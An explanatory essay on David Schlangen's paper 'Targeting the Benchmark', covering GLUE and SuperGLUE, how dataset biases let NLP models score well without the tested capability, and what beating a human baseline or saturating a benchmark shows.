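# David Schlangen's "Targeting the Benchmark" and what success on a language benchmark shows

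## What is the paper, and what research practice does it examine?

David Schlangen's *Targeting the Benchmark* is a short paper on research method in natural language processing (NLP), the building of computer systems that handle human language. Schlangen, a computational linguist at the University of Potsdam, published it in August 2021 in the proceedings of the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), pages 670 to 674. Schlangen describes a common practice in the field and asks what could justify it, without reporting any experiments. One group of researchers publishes a language task with a dataset and a first system, the baseline model, and argues that the task is hard enough to serve as a benchmark, a common test for comparing systems. Other groups soon improve on the baseline, attention often moves to a new task, and the process repeats. Researchers seldom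 explain why this is progress, or what it is progress towards. Schlangen tries to reconstruct the missing argument and concludes that the practice succeeds only to the extent that progress on one task carries over to others.

### The parts of a benchmark

Quanta Magazine's *Machines Beat Humans on a Reading Test. But Do They Understand?* (2019) explains the subject to lay readers with a test item from a benchmark called GLUE. A system receives the sentence "President Trump landed in Iraq for the start of a seven-day visit" and has to decide whether it follows that Trump is on an overseas visit. The correct answer is yes. Researchers call this kind of problem textual entailment, or natural language inference.

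Schlangen treats entailment as one example of a *language task*, a mapping from inputs to outputs or actions with natural language on at least one side. In entailment, the input is a pair of sentences and the output is a label. Every task has an *intensional description*, which states in words what the task is, such as "decide whether the second sentence follows from the first". Most also have an *extensional description*, a dataset of example inputs with their correct outputs. The appendix to an earlier version of the paper, *Language Tasks and Language Games* (Schlangen, 2019), formally defines a language task as a tuple (S, A, L, D), where S is a set of states, A is a set of actions, L is a function that assigns an action to each state, and D is the description in words to which L has to conform.

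A benchmark is a task, or a collection of tasks, together with a dataset and a scoring rule. Developers fit their system to the dataset's *training data*, which include the right answers, and then measure it on *test data* that it has not seen. The largest entailment task in *GLUE* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2018) has 393,000 sentence pairs for training and 20,000 for testing. *GLUE* keeps the test answers for several tasks private, so developers have to upload their system's answers to a website for scoring. The site publishes a *leaderboard*, a ranking of all submitted systems, based on the average of their task scores, with each task counting equally.

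A *human baseline* is the score a sample of people got on the same benchmark, published for comparison with machines. Nangia and Bowman (2019) produced the one for GLUE in *Human vs. Muppet*. They hired crowdworkers, gave them short instructions and 20 practice examples per task, collected five answers to each test item, and used the majority answer as the human answer. On the item about Trump's visit, the human answer would be marked correct if most of the five workers recognized that Iraq is overseas.

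The last two terms, *pre-training* and *fine-tuning*, describe how the systems learn. In pre-training, a neural network learns to predict words in a large amount of ordinary text. Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018), in *BERT*, used about 3.3 billion words from books and the English Wikipedia. They picked 15 per cent of the word positions at random, hid the words in most of them, and trained the network to recover the originals from the context on both sides. For example, if "born" is hidden in a sentence saying that George Bush was born in Connecticut in 1946, the network should supply it. Nobody has to label the text, because it already contains the answers. In fine-tuning, developers train the pre-trained network further on labelled examples of one task, such as the entailment pairs. Devlin and colleagues used a separate copy of the network for each task and could reproduce any of their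 fine-tuning results in an hour or less on a single specialised processor.

### GLUE and SuperGLUE

GLUE, short for General Language Understanding Evaluation, dates from April 2018. Its organisers, from New York University, the University of Washington and DeepMind, built it from nine existing English datasets, chosen on the grounds that the field had already implicitly accepted them as challenging and interesting.

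| Dataset | What the system has to judge | Training examples |
|---|---|---|
| CoLA | Whether a sentence is grammatical | 8,500 |
| SST-2 | Whether a sentence from a film review is positive or negative | 67,000 |
| MRPC | Whether two sentences from the news mean the same | 3,700 |
| QQP | Whether two questions from the website Quora mean the same | 364,000 |
| STS-B | How similar two sentences are, from 1 to 5 | 7,000 |
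| MNLI | Whether one sentence entails another, contradicts it or does neither | 393,000 |
| QNLI | Whether a sentence from Wikipedia answers a question | 105,000 |
| RTE | Whether one sentence entails another | 2,500 |
| WNLI | What a pronoun refers to, recast as an entailment problem | 634 |

Wang and colleagues deliberately used small training sets so that a good score would require knowledge that a system could share across tasks. They expected a system trained from scratch on each task to fall behind where examples were scarce.

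When GLUE launched, the best average score was 70.0 out of 100, according to Nangia and Bowman. OpenAI's pre-trained network GPT reached 72.8 in June 2018, and BERT reached 80.5 that October. In February 2019, Nangia and Bowman added the first overall human baseline, 87.1. On 24 May 2019 the best system's score was 83.9, and people were still ahead on six of the nine tasks, including by more than 30 points on the pronoun task WNLI. Samuel Bowman told Quanta Magazine that Microsoft and Alibaba were overtaking each other week by week that spring as they tuned their models. By early July the top score was 88.4. In October five systems ranked above the human baseline, and nearly every entry on the leaderboard was a variant or extension of BERT.

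This was fast by the standards of the field. Shared tests had driven NLP research for decades. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2020), in *Utility is in the Eye of the User*, trace the practice to the MUC evaluations, which they cite from 1995. Ruder (2021), in *Challenges and Opportunities in NLP Benchmarking*, reports that systems took more than 15 years to pass the human score on classic tests of handwriting and speech recognition, but only about a year on GLUE.

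GLUE's organisers responded with a harder test, *SuperGLUE* (Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues, 2019). They explained that GLUE left too little room for improvement to measure further progress, although its larger aims remained unmet. As evidence that those aims were unmet, they cited a set of hand-written entailment problems that accompanies GLUE but does not count towards the ranking. Systems scored 0.42 on these problems and people scored 0.80, on a scale where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The first version of *SuperGLUE* went online on 2 May 2019, when people still outscored systems on GLUE.

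SuperGLUE has eight tasks. Two of them, RTE and the pronoun task, come from GLUE, where they were the hardest for machines. To find the rest, the organisers put out a public call, received about 30 proposals and tested the suitable ones on both BERT and people. They wanted tasks that most college-educated speakers of English could do and that existing systems could not. The new tasks also go beyond judging single sentences and sentence pairs. In one, the system reads a paragraph about Barq's root beer, which mentions that the Coca-Cola Company bottles it, and answers whether the drink is a Pepsi product. In another, it decides whether a shadow on the grass was more likely caused by the sun rising or by someone cutting the grass. A third asks whether "board" has the same sense in "room and board" as in a sentence about nailing boards across windows.

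When SuperGLUE appeared, the best BERT-based system that Wang and colleagues tested averaged 71.5, against 89.8 for people. They described this as a gap of nearly 20 points and expected it to be hard to close. It was widest on the pronoun task, at about 35 points. Because the organisers had dropped proposed tasks that were too easy for BERT, the gap is a poor estimate of how far machines were from people in language ability generally. SuperGLUE worked as a fresh target only briefly, and by 2021 Ruder listed it among the benchmarks on which systems had passed the human score.

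GLUE and SuperGLUE follow Schlangen's cycle closely, except that they bundle existing datasets, while the cycle typically begins with a new one. Schlangen cites both benchmarks only in passing, as examples of testing on a collection of tasks. His own example, which he follows through successive datasets, is answering questions about images. Bowman, who helped build GLUE and SuperGLUE, described the field in much the same way to Quanta Magazine. He said the goal was to "keep coming up with harder problems that represent language understanding" and to keep solving them. Schlangen asks in what sense such problems represent language understanding.

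### From the 2019 preprint to the ACL paper

Schlangen first presented the argument in *Language Tasks and Language Games*, a preprint from August 2019, GLUE's busiest year. The preprint is longer than the ACL paper and wider in scope. Besides single-step tasks, it covers "micro worlds" and dialogue games. Micro worlds are simulated environments that respond to what a system does. Dialogue games are constructed activities in which players pursue a goal mainly by producing and understanding language. Schlangen reasoned that a theory of what makes a good test should cover such settings too, because people use language in repeated exchanges within a situation.

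In the preprint, Schlangen opens with the half-joking remark that seemingly every other paper in the field introduces a new task and a new dataset, and he gives his only figures for how common the practice was in a footnote. He searched the 2018 proceedings of ACL and of EMNLP, another leading conference in the field, and got 94 hits for "introduce new dataset", 20 for "introduce new corpus" and 101 for "introduce new task". He concludes, "Not quite, but not very far". The count is rough, because one paper may account for several hits and Schlangen doesn't give the total number of papers. It still makes it plausible that he was describing a routine rather than a few prominent cases, and his later argument does not depend on the exact share.

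A second preprint, Schlangen (2020), followed in July 2020 under the final title, *Targeting the Benchmark*. It left out the worlds and games and concentrated on benchmarks. The reasoning is nearly the same as in the published paper, but two passages differ. A footnote that is missing from the ACL version compared training NLP systems on material from the benchmark that tests them to a school preparing its pupils specifically for the tests. Schlangen remarked that in a school people would see this as undermining the test's value. The endings also differ. In 2020 Schlangen contrasted people, who can pick up a new task from a description and a few examples, with models, which needed huge amounts of data, and suggested that tasks might in future serve only as measures and no longer as targets. In 2021 he ended with a more definite proposal, a curriculum of tasks ordered by complexity, and left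 the details to later work.

### Later use, and the connection to human baselines

Researchers still cite the paper for the cycle it describes. Hernández-Orallo's preprint *Artificiality's First Exam* (October 2026) cites it twice, both times with a 2019 paper by Zellers and colleagues, to support the point that benchmarks saturate and then need replacing. A benchmark is saturated when the best systems score so close to its ceiling that their scores no longer distinguish them. Hernández-Orallo calls this pattern "challenge-solve-and-replace dynamics" and attributes it to stronger models, developers who tune for the test, and test items that leak into training data. Those explanations are his own. Schlangen observed that research often moves on once systems have improved, but he did not ask why benchmarks saturate. Hernández-Orallo therefore proposes a different remedy, a test that can generate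 ever harder items on demand. This would help with a shortage of difficult tests but would leave open what a score on a language benchmark shows about language.

"Targeting the Benchmark" (2021) examines the assumptions needed to treat a higher benchmark score as evidence of greater language ability. Schlangen doesn't mention human baselines or leaderboards, or take a position on whether machines have beaten people at anything, but his analysis applies to such claims. In 2019, for example, a headline announced that a machine had beaten humans at understanding language because it scored 88.4 on one benchmark and crowdworkers scored 87.1. Those scores show that the machine's answers matched the benchmark's answer key somewhat better than the crowdworkers' answers did. A conclusion about understanding also requires assuming that the datasets represent their tasks well and that the tasks require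 the abilities people use to understand language. These assumptions are no safer when one of the scores belongs to people. The crowdworkers were already known to understand English on grounds other than their score, and there were no such grounds for the machine.

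## What must hold before a good score counts as progress?

Schlangen reconstructs the argument that a good score shows progress in modelling how people use language. In this argument, a model does well on a dataset, the dataset represents a task, the task requires certain capabilities, and competent language users have and use those capabilities. If any step fails, the score may still be correct, but it is no longer evidence about language competence.

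Schlangen writes C_T for the set of capabilities that an agent must have to be good at task T, and C_L for the set that a competent language user has and uses. Proponents of a benchmark assume that C_T ⊆ C_L, meaning that everything the task requires is part of language competence. A model that is good at T must have C_T, so building one amounts to modelling part of C_L, which is progress towards modelling the whole. On this reasoning, any task with an interesting C_T is a good task.

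Schlangen illustrates the argument informally with a quotation from the creators of MNLI, the largest entailment task in GLUE. They wrote that a model "must handle" quantification (words such as "all" and "some"), coreference, tense, belief, ambiguity and more. All of these phenomena plausibly belong to C_L. The main difficulty is the word "must", because a model might score well on MNLI without handling them.

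### Checking a dataset against its task

To collect a dataset, researchers turn the task description into an instruction that annotators can follow. For entailment, they might ask whether sentence B could normally also describe a situation that sentence A describes well. Schlangen distinguishes two checks on the resulting data. *Verifying* it means checking that the answers are correct according to the task description, and the field has standard methods for this. *Validating* it means arguing that the examples represent the task well, which is a less formal process. A set of giraffe photographs with accurate captions would pass verification but would be a poor sample of image description in general, though perhaps a good one of giraffe description.

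Another check is to withhold information that the task should require. If a model still does well without it, the dataset represents the task poorly. Schlangen again uses giraffes as an example, though the numbers here are invented. Suppose a dataset has 1,000 pairs of a picture and a statement, and a system has to decide whether each statement is true of its picture. The 500 statements that mention giraffes are all true, and the other 500 are all false. A program that answers "true" whenever a statement contains the word "giraffe", and "false" otherwise, gets all 1,000 right without using the pictures.

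A milder bias is also a problem. If only 400 of the giraffe statements are true and 400 of the others are false, the same program scores 80 per cent. A system that scores 85 per cent with the pictures beats it by only 5 points. One remedy is to give every statement two pictures, one that makes it true and one that makes it false. A program that ignores the pictures answers the same way both times, so it gets one of each pair right and scores 50 per cent, whatever words it looks for.

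### The case of visual question answering

Something similar happened with visual question answering between 2015 and 2017. In *VQA*, Agrawal, Lu and colleagues (2015) published about 614,000 questions on 205,000 photographs. They told the question writers to stump a "smart robot" and to ask only questions that required the image. They argued that the task requires a vast set of capabilities, from recognising the cheese on a pizza to commonsense reasoning.

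People scored 83.30 per cent when they saw the photograph and 40.81 when they didn't, and Agrawal and colleagues concluded that visual understanding was critical. Their own neural network's results suggest otherwise. It scored 57.75 per cent with the photographs, and a version that received only the question scored 50.39. On yes/no questions the two versions were about 2 points apart. The question-only version did better than people who hadn't seen the photographs, presumably because it had learned from the training data which answers were common.

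In *Revisiting Visual Question Answering Baselines*, Jabri, Joulin and van der Maaten (2016) withheld even more of the input. They used Visual7W, a similar dataset with four answer choices per question, so guessing yields 25 per cent. Their classifier scored 67.1 per cent, the best result at the time. It scored 58.5 per cent without the photograph and 52.9 per cent with only the answer choices, slightly above the 52.1 per cent of an earlier system that used both the question and the photograph. Jabri and his colleagues concluded that existing systems did not perform significantly better than systems designed to exploit dataset biases.

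Some of the bias arose because people wrote the questions while looking at the photograph, so they tended to ask about a clock tower only when there was one. Goyal, Khot and colleagues (2016), in *Making the V in VQA Matter*, found that answering "yes" to every question beginning "Do you see a" gave 87 per cent accuracy. To pair each question with two pictures that had different answers, they showed workers 24 similar photographs and asked for one on which the question still made sense but had a different answer. Workers could not find one for 22 per cent of the questions.

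Systems trained on the old data lost 6 to 7 points on the balanced version. After training on the balanced data, a question-only network scored 43.01 per cent, and its counterpart that also used the photographs scored 51.62. The gap was 8.6 points, up from 6.2 on the original data. Goyal and colleagues acknowledge that the bias had shrunk but not disappeared. Schlangen therefore calls the new dataset "less biased (and hence more valid)".

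Researchers still use this kind of test, which now also detects a problem the giraffe example does not cover. In *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*, Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o the multiple-choice questions from MMMU, a benchmark of college-level problems with images, but left out the images. It got 52.3 per cent right. To see whether patterns in the benchmark explained this, they repeatedly trained a smaller model on the text of most of the questions and tested it on the rest. On MMMU the training made almost no difference (34.2 before, 33.6 after). On VSI-Bench, which uses question templates, the same procedure raised the score from 24.7 to 42.7. GPT-4o's success on MMMU therefore probably came from knowledge gained in pre-training, so rebalancing the answers would do little to reduce it.

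Some datasets are hard to solve without the media their questions depend on. In *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026), GPT-6 Astra attempted 522 visual tasks three times each with the images and other media removed, and passed only 4 of them on all three attempts. Such a result depends on which model researchers test. In *Are Multimodal Benchmarks Really Useful?* (2026), Zhang, Zeng and colleagues point out this weakness in methods that rely on model responses alone. They evaluated their own method partly against human labels on 3,000 questions, which recorded whether each question could be answered from the text alone, the image alone, either one alone, or only the two together.

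### From the task to the capabilities

These tests count against a dataset first and against its task only indirectly, since someone may be able to collect better data for the same task. Whether the task is worth modelling depends on what it is for, and Schlangen distinguishes three kinds:

- A *product task*, such as translation or search, has direct value to consumers.
- An *annotation task* has a description that comes from linguistic theory and produces a linguistic object, for instance a diagram of a sentence's grammar, which another program may use.
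- A *benchmark task* has value only because it tests a particular ability and separates learners that have more of it from learners that have less.

A translation program that relies on crude statistics is still useful to someone who needs a translation. But few people need a program to tell them whether the sunrise caused a shadow on the grass, which is a question from one SuperGLUE task. If a program can answer such questions using crude statistics, the task no longer serves its purpose.

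The value of a benchmark task therefore depends on the claim that it requires certain capabilities. That claim has to be true, and a model that succeeds without the crucial information is evidence against it, even if people do need the capability for the same task. The claim should also be precise enough to be wrong, a standard Schlangen takes from the philosopher Karl Popper. "This task involves the ability to do this task" is trivially true, whereas "This task involves computing the syntactic structure of a sentence" could be false, and stating it requires a term from linguistic theory. On the slides for his ACL talk, Schlangen observed that researchers justify their tasks in the language of psychology and linguistics but without the theory. He also left open that there might be "a principled argument for why we needn't care".

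Two more criteria, separability and exhaustivity, concern how a capability relates to the rest of language. Schlangen defines them most fully in the 2019 preprint. The capabilities in C_T are *separable* if they are independent enough of the rest of C_L that a solution tailored to them does not damage the other capabilities. A task is *exhaustive* for a capability if it brings out every aspect of that capability. A model built for this task alone could then supply the capability to any other task that needs it.

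The pronoun task in GLUE probably falls short on both criteria. Working out what "it" refers to often takes knowledge of the world, so the capability is hard to separate from others. The items are also too short to include a pronoun that refers back several turns in a conversation. Schlangen treats both criteria as matters of degree. A researcher can always narrow the claim to "pronoun resolution as this task requires it", but a good score is then weaker evidence about anything beyond the task.

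The last condition is *transferability*, which means that what a model has learned about a capability on one task must be usable on other tasks that involve that capability. Schlangen notes that this is strictly a property of models, not of tasks. Two models could get the same score on the pronoun task even if only one had learned something it could use elsewhere. In the 2021 text, Schlangen also specifies that the model must have learned it, "and not just the modeller". A researcher may well learn from a benchmark how to build better networks, but this is a different kind of progress.

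### When the test is also the training material

Transferability matters so much because of how NLP researchers used benchmarks at the time. In computing generally, a benchmark is a fixed workload run on a finished system whose main purpose is something else. Intelligence tests are similar, because the people who take them already function in the world and did not learn to think from the test. But a BERT-based entailment system learned the task from the benchmark's own training examples and usually had no use outside it.

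Schlangen concludes that such a benchmark can test to what extent an algorithm A can learn a capability c from a dataset D, but cannot answer the question "to what extent does system Σ possess capability c". Machine learning researchers had long tested algorithms in this way, on unrelated datasets about flowers or credit records. Language datasets, however, all concern the same underlying phenomenon, so it is reasonable to expect success on one to bear on the others.

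The contrast has since weakened. In the tests without images, GPT-4o and GPT-6 Astra were general-purpose systems answering a fixed set of questions, which is closer to what benchmarking usually means in computing.

According to Schlangen, a model M's success on a dataset D shows only that D contains the information needed to do the task as D presents it, and that a learning algorithm of M's type can pick up that information. To claim that M has modelled the task T itself, one has to be convinced that D represents T faithfully. A second dataset D′ that implements the same task differently would add support. The algorithm should at least be able to learn D′ as well, and the evidence is stronger if M, trained only on D, also performs well on D′.

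Jabri and colleagues had run such an experiment, training their classifier on the VQA dataset and testing it on Visual7W, which uses photographs from the same collection. It scored 53.8 per cent, against 67.1 when they trained it on Visual7W. A version that received the answers and photographs but no questions scored 63.8 when trained on Visual7W and 29.4, close to guessing, when trained on VQA. So the full classifier had learned something that carried over to the second dataset, while the version without questions had relied almost entirely on patterns specific to its training dataset. Some of the full classifier's drop may come from differences in answer phrasing between the two datasets.

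Schlangen cautiously suggests that if a new model M′ adds an architectural innovation and beats M on the same data, the innovation may have caused the improvement, and M′ may be a better account of C_T. Visual question answering shows why caution is needed. In a 2016 competition, the top four systems were within 0.15 points of each other on yes/no questions. Goyal and colleagues suggest that bias in the questions made very different models score about the same. A comparison of architectures on such data could easily miss a real improvement, or reward a design for exploiting the bias.

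If adding the same pre-trained model improves the models for two tasks, Schlangen infers that whatever the pre-trained model captures is common to both tasks, and so involves the capability they supposedly share. If it helps with some tasks and not others, researchers can use it to group the tasks, though they still need theory to say what each group has in common. But a pre-trained model may help with two tasks because their datasets share a shortcut. And a pre-trained model that helps with nearly every task, as BERT did on GLUE, does little to sort tasks into groups.

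### Schlangen's verdict and the two endings

Schlangen sees "enormous progress" by the field's own standards. Models keep improving on established tasks, and researchers have collected better datasets, with fewer exploitable biases, for many tasks. He finds much less work on what success at one task implies for another. Researchers are rarely explicit about how tasks connect to capabilities. They also have no theory of how, or whether, language competence divides into capabilities that a system could learn separately and then assemble. Without such a theory, a list of solved tasks does not show how much of C_L the models cover. Later research has produced some evidence on the links between tasks.

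The 2020 draft and the 2021 paper share this diagnosis but end with different responses to it. The draft treats tasks as measures rather than targets, because human language competence grows from simpler interactions to more complex ones, whereas models start from scratch on each task. Schlangen therefore suggests that the real benchmark might be the course of development. In the published paper, the curriculum is a hierarchy of inclusion as well as complexity, and Schlangen makes progress along it the target.

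The two proposals are more similar than they sound, since both replace the single score with a path of development. The later one requires more work, because somebody has to determine the order of the tasks. Ordering them by inclusion would also yield predictions. If the capabilities needed for task T are a subset of those needed for task T′, a model that succeeds at T′ should also succeed at T. If it fails at T, either the ordering is wrong or the model did T′ by some other means.

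### Uptake, and an objection

Within months of Schlangen's draft, Paullada, Raji and colleagues (2020) adopted its distinctions and extended them beyond language in *Data and its (dis)contents*, a survey of how machine learning researchers make and use datasets. If a task matters because of a practical use, such as transcribing speech, they ask that the task match that use and that the data resemble what the system will encounter. If it matters because it illustrates a human capability, they follow Schlangen in requiring that success depend on capabilities that one can define outside the task and that transfer to other tasks.

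They also warn that shortcuts can make a bad task look legitimate, a risk Schlangen does not raise. One of their examples is a 2020 competition that asked systems to use students' short written answers to reproduce a ranking of those students by IQ scores and grades. A system may beat the baseline on such data even if the answers hold no real information about intelligence.

Subramonian, Daumé and colleagues (2023), in *It Takes Two to Tango*, object that Schlangen assumes people broadly agree on what a task is. They distinguish disagreement about what a task is from disagreement about how well a benchmark measures it. To support their objection, they surveyed 46 NLP practitioners on eight tasks, asking among other things how clearly and consistently the field defines each one, on a scale from 1 to 6. No task got a 6 from every respondent. Entailment and sentiment analysis looked least settled,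 with ratings from 2 to 6, while machine translation and coreference resolution seemed better defined. Respondents who found a task clear tended to think better of its benchmarks, though the association was weak.

The survey is modest evidence. Thirty-two of the 46 respondents were academic researchers, and the sample over-represents English speakers and probably people in the United States. Subramonian and colleagues also asked how clear the tasks seemed but did not compare respondents' definitions of them, so two people could both rate entailment a 6 and mean different things by it. Few ratings fell below 4, so most respondents thought the tasks at least fairly clear.

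More directly, they reviewed the papers that introduced the benchmarks and found that creators of benchmarks for the same task claim to test overlapping but different capabilities. In summarisation, for example, one benchmark's creators stress producing new wording, while another's stress knowledge from outside the text. This could be a difference of emphasis as much as a disagreement.

The objection is partly unfair to Schlangen. He writes that researchers usually describe tasks only informally, warns that a task has to be clear enough to "pose an unambiguous challenge", and cites a study in which annotators disagreed about entailment though neither side was at fault. But he treats this as a problem to handle when verifying a dataset, and in his notation each task has a single set C_T. If researchers understand entailment differently, there are several such sets, and there is no single answer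 to whether a dataset represents "the" task.

Schlangen's argument still holds if the people who use it first say which version of the task they mean. Subramonian and colleagues similarly recommend that benchmark creators state which capabilities they believe the task involves and why. Such statements do not settle how to score an item on which competent readers disagree. One MNLI item asks whether "Isn't a woman's body her most personal property?" entails "Isn't a woman's body sacred property?" Three annotators chose entailment and two chose neutral, so the answer key has entailment, and a system that answers "neutral" is marked wrong.

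## What does it show when a system beats the human baseline?

In a footnote to the 2021 paper, Schlangen writes that people may need a capability for a task that a model can do without it, because people "wouldn't be able to pick up the statistical correlations that could be exploited".

This point bears directly on human baselines, though Schlangen does not apply it to them. A good score is evidence of a capability only to the extent that the test-taker needed that capability to get it. On the invented giraffe dataset, the program that only checks for the word "giraffe" gets all 1,000 items right. Suppose people look at every picture and get 970 right because their attention sometimes lapses. The program beats them by 3 percentage points even though it cannot process images. If people had also got all 1,000 right, the scores would be equal but the capabilities would still differ.

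The crowdworkers who set GLUE's human baseline had only 20 practice examples per task, which is rarely enough to discover that a particular word tends to go with a particular answer. Still, Schlangen says only that people might answer without relying on cues, and they do sometimes use them. People answered many of the visual questions correctly without seeing the photograph.

*What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues, 2023) collects several cases of real models taking such shortcuts. On several entailment datasets, models did surprisingly well when they saw only the second sentence of each pair, often because a single word, such as a negation, revealed the answer. The accuracy of a question-answering system fell from 76 per cent to below 2 per cent on items where neither the question nor the answer had appeared in its training data.

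Even without shortcuts, systems and people can have similar total scores but different strengths. *Do LLMs and Humans Find the Same Questions Difficult?* (Sugiura, Yamada and colleagues, 2025) compared language models with people on Japanese quiz questions. The models had more trouble than people with answers that have no Wikipedia entry, and also struggled with questions that require a number.

### Schlangen on SuperGLUE

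Two years after the ACL paper, Schlangen (2023) notes in *On General Language Understanding* that the best system on SuperGLUE had scored 91.3, against 89.8 for people. He says this could mean either that machines have achieved general language understanding or that the benchmark fails to capture its breadth, and he reports that the consensus favours the second reading. In the rest of the paper, which contains no experiments, he considers what "general" and "understanding" ought to mean and arrives at three desiderata.

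First, a model should cover different kinds of situations in which people use language. Schlangen sorts these by how interactive they are and by how much background the participants share. A conversation between a parent and a small child is highly interactive and relies on a lot of shared background, while a technical article has little of either. Children start with the first kind and reach the second through schooling. The large benchmarks of the time tested only writing like the technical article, so a model could score high on them without being tested on most of the range.

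Schlangen's second desideratum is that people who measure understanding should state what they take it to be. His own sketch includes knowledge of the language, knowledge of the world and a mental model of the situation described. In one SuperGLUE sentence, a ball crashes through a table "because it was made of styrofoam". A reader who pictures the event and knows that styrofoam is weak will take "it" to be the table. Without an account of understanding like this, nobody can judge a test's *construct validity*, which is how well it measures the unobservable thing it is supposed to measure.

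The third desideratum concerns what an answer is worth to the person who receives it. Benchmark scoring treats a correct answer as a symptom of some inner state. In ordinary life an answer is also a commitment, so the listener may ask for reasons and hold someone responsible if they are bad. Schlangen doubts that such commitment can ever be separated from human involvement. He therefore ends by suggesting that large language models may be able to *model* language understanding although they cannot understand language. No benchmark score could confirm or refute this conclusion, which depends on a philosophical view of meaning.

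Both of Schlangen's readings assume that the figure of 89.8 is accurate. A third possibility is that it is a poor measure of what people can do.

### How SuperGLUE measured people

Declerck and colleagues investigated this possibility by checking how each human score was obtained. They compared people with the five systems that had the highest average scores at the time. They count ten tasks because they add two diagnostic sets (AX-g and AX-b) to the eight that determine the ranking.

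| Task | What the test-taker has to do | People | Best of the five systems | Test items that people answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | Answer a yes/no question about a paragraph | 89.0 | 92.4 | 100 of 3,245 |
| CB | Judge whether a text entails a clause it contains | 95.8 | 98.6 | 100 of 250 |
| COPA | Choose the more plausible cause or effect | 100.0 | 99.4 | 100 of 500 |
| MultiRC | Mark each suggested answer as true or false | 81.8 | 89.6 | all 166 |
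| ReCoRD | Answer reading questions that need common sense | 91.7 | 96.4 | all 10,000 |
| RTE | Judge whether one text entails another | 93.6 | 96.0 | 500 of 3,000 |
| WiC | Judge whether a word has the same sense twice | 80.0 | 77.7 | 300 of 1,400 |
| WSC | Work out what a pronoun refers to | 100.0 | 98.6 | all 146 |
| AX-g | Resolve pronouns, as a check for gender bias | 99.3 | 100.0 | 100 of 356 |
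| AX-b | Solve hand-written entailment problems | 76.6 | 72.9 | 100 of 1,104 |

Machines led people on six of the ten tasks, including five of the eight ranked ones. The sixth was AX-g, where only one of the five systems scored above people. That system scored −0.4 on AX-b, where guessing yields about 0.

The human score of 89 on BoolQ is based on 100 items, too few to show whether the best system, which scored 92.4, did better than people. If those items were a random sample, the standard error of the human score is √(0.89 × 0.11 / 100), or about 3.1 points, and the 95 per cent margin is about 6 points either way. People's score on the full test set could therefore plausibly be anywhere from 83 to 95. With about 350 items, the margin would have been slightly smaller than the system's 3.4-point lead.

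This objection is weaker for some tasks than for others. On RTE, where people answered 500 items, the margin of error on their score is about 2.1 points, slightly less than the machine's lead of 2.4. On MultiRC and ReCoRD, people answered every item and still trailed the machine by 7.8 and 4.7 points. A small random sample also makes a score less certain without biasing it, so the human score could as easily be too high as too low.

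Other features of the tests probably did lower the human scores. Pay ranged from $3.60 an hour on ReCoRD to $23.75 on the tasks that SuperGLUE's organisers ran themselves, and the rate for MultiRC is unknown. Declerck and colleagues suspect that low pay explains part of the gap on ReCoRD, though they did not repeat the test with better-paid workers. On most tasks the human answer was the majority vote of several people, which removes individual mistakes, but on WiC the baseline was the average of individual scores, so it reflects how a typical person did rather than a group.

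The answer keys contain mistakes too. One BoolQ passage says that shower gel is a perfectly acceptable substitute for shampoo, but the key marks "true" as the answer to whether it is bad to wash your hair with shower gel. The key for one MultiRC item marks "Mass of the object" as correct and "The object's mass" as incorrect. At a conference in Copenhagen, 25 participants judged six WiC items, and the majority disagreed with the key on three of them. For instance, most thought that "fall" has different senses in "fall asleep" and "fell to pieces". All three items also appear in Declerck and colleagues' list of problematic items, so the exercise does not show how common such items are.

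A faulty answer key lowers everyone's score unless the test-taker can predict the faults. Bowman and Dahl (2021), in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, explain how a machine might do so. They ask whether "Ed ate a burrito" entails "Ed ate a sandwich". Most American speakers would say no, but some pedants and regulators have argued for yes. A person answers from their own judgement, while a trained model has seen thousands of other people's answers and can learn which one annotators usually give. It may then match the key better than any individual without being better at entailment. As in Schlangen's footnote, people and machines can reach a high score in different ways, but here the machine does so by learning the annotators' habits.

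Declerck and colleagues conclude that there was no real evidence of superhuman language ability in 2023. They add that nobody could claim people were still better either, without a fair comparison.

### Human parity and saturation

Beating the human baseline on a benchmark is different from saturating it, though reports that machines have passed people often claim both. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) defines saturation by how close the best models are to each other and to the benchmark's ceiling, without reference to people. If the models score alike but are not near the ceiling, perhaps because they share a weakness, the benchmark has only *stagnated*.

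A benchmark task may barely separate systems even when they all score below humans. On SuperGLUE's WiC task, for example, five systems scored between 77.1 and 77.7, while the human score was 80.0. Systems can also all score above humans and still differ enough for a benchmark to rank them.

Akhtar and colleagues measure saturation by dividing the gap between the best and fifth-best scores by its standard error, the amount by which the gap might vary by chance. They call the result R. The saturation index is exp(−R²), which is near 1 when the gap is small compared with its standard error and near 0 when it is large. Because a few test sets are very large, they use the square root of the number of items instead of the number itself. Of the 60 text benchmarks they studied, 29 scored at least 0.7, which they count as high saturation, and 14 of those scored at least 0.9.

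These counts depend heavily on the square root. On BoolQ, the five systems score between 90.5 and 92.4. With the square root, the 3,245 items count as about 57, which gives a standard error of 5.2 points and an index of about 0.88. With all the items counted, the standard error is 0.7 points and the index falls below 0.001. When Akhtar and colleagues tested this choice on their whole sample, the order of the benchmarks hardly changed, but only 18 per cent of the benchmarks stayed in the same saturation band, out of five. The ranking is therefore more trustworthy than the figure of 29.

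The most consistent predictors of saturation were a benchmark's age and the size of its test set. Age predicted saturation in a regression that controlled for other properties. In the raw figures, the share of saturated benchmarks rises only from 43 per cent among those under two years old to 55 per cent among those over five, and this trend is not statistically significant. Benchmarks with larger test sets were less saturated, partly because more items mean a smaller standard error in the formula. Keeping the test answers private made no detectable difference, but only four benchmarks did so.

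Saturation can also be good news. Akhtar and colleagues point out that if the best models cluster near the ceiling of a valid benchmark, the task may be solved. Schlangen raised the question of benchmark validity in 2021, and it cannot be settled with a saturation index.

### Repairing benchmarks without underrating models

Bowman and Dahl respond to saturation by asking for better benchmarks that meet four criteria. A good score should imply robust performance on the task, within the kind of text the benchmark covers. The answer key should be accurate and handle ambiguous items properly. The test should be large or hard enough to detect differences that matter. It should also expose harmful social biases and give developers no incentive to build biased systems.

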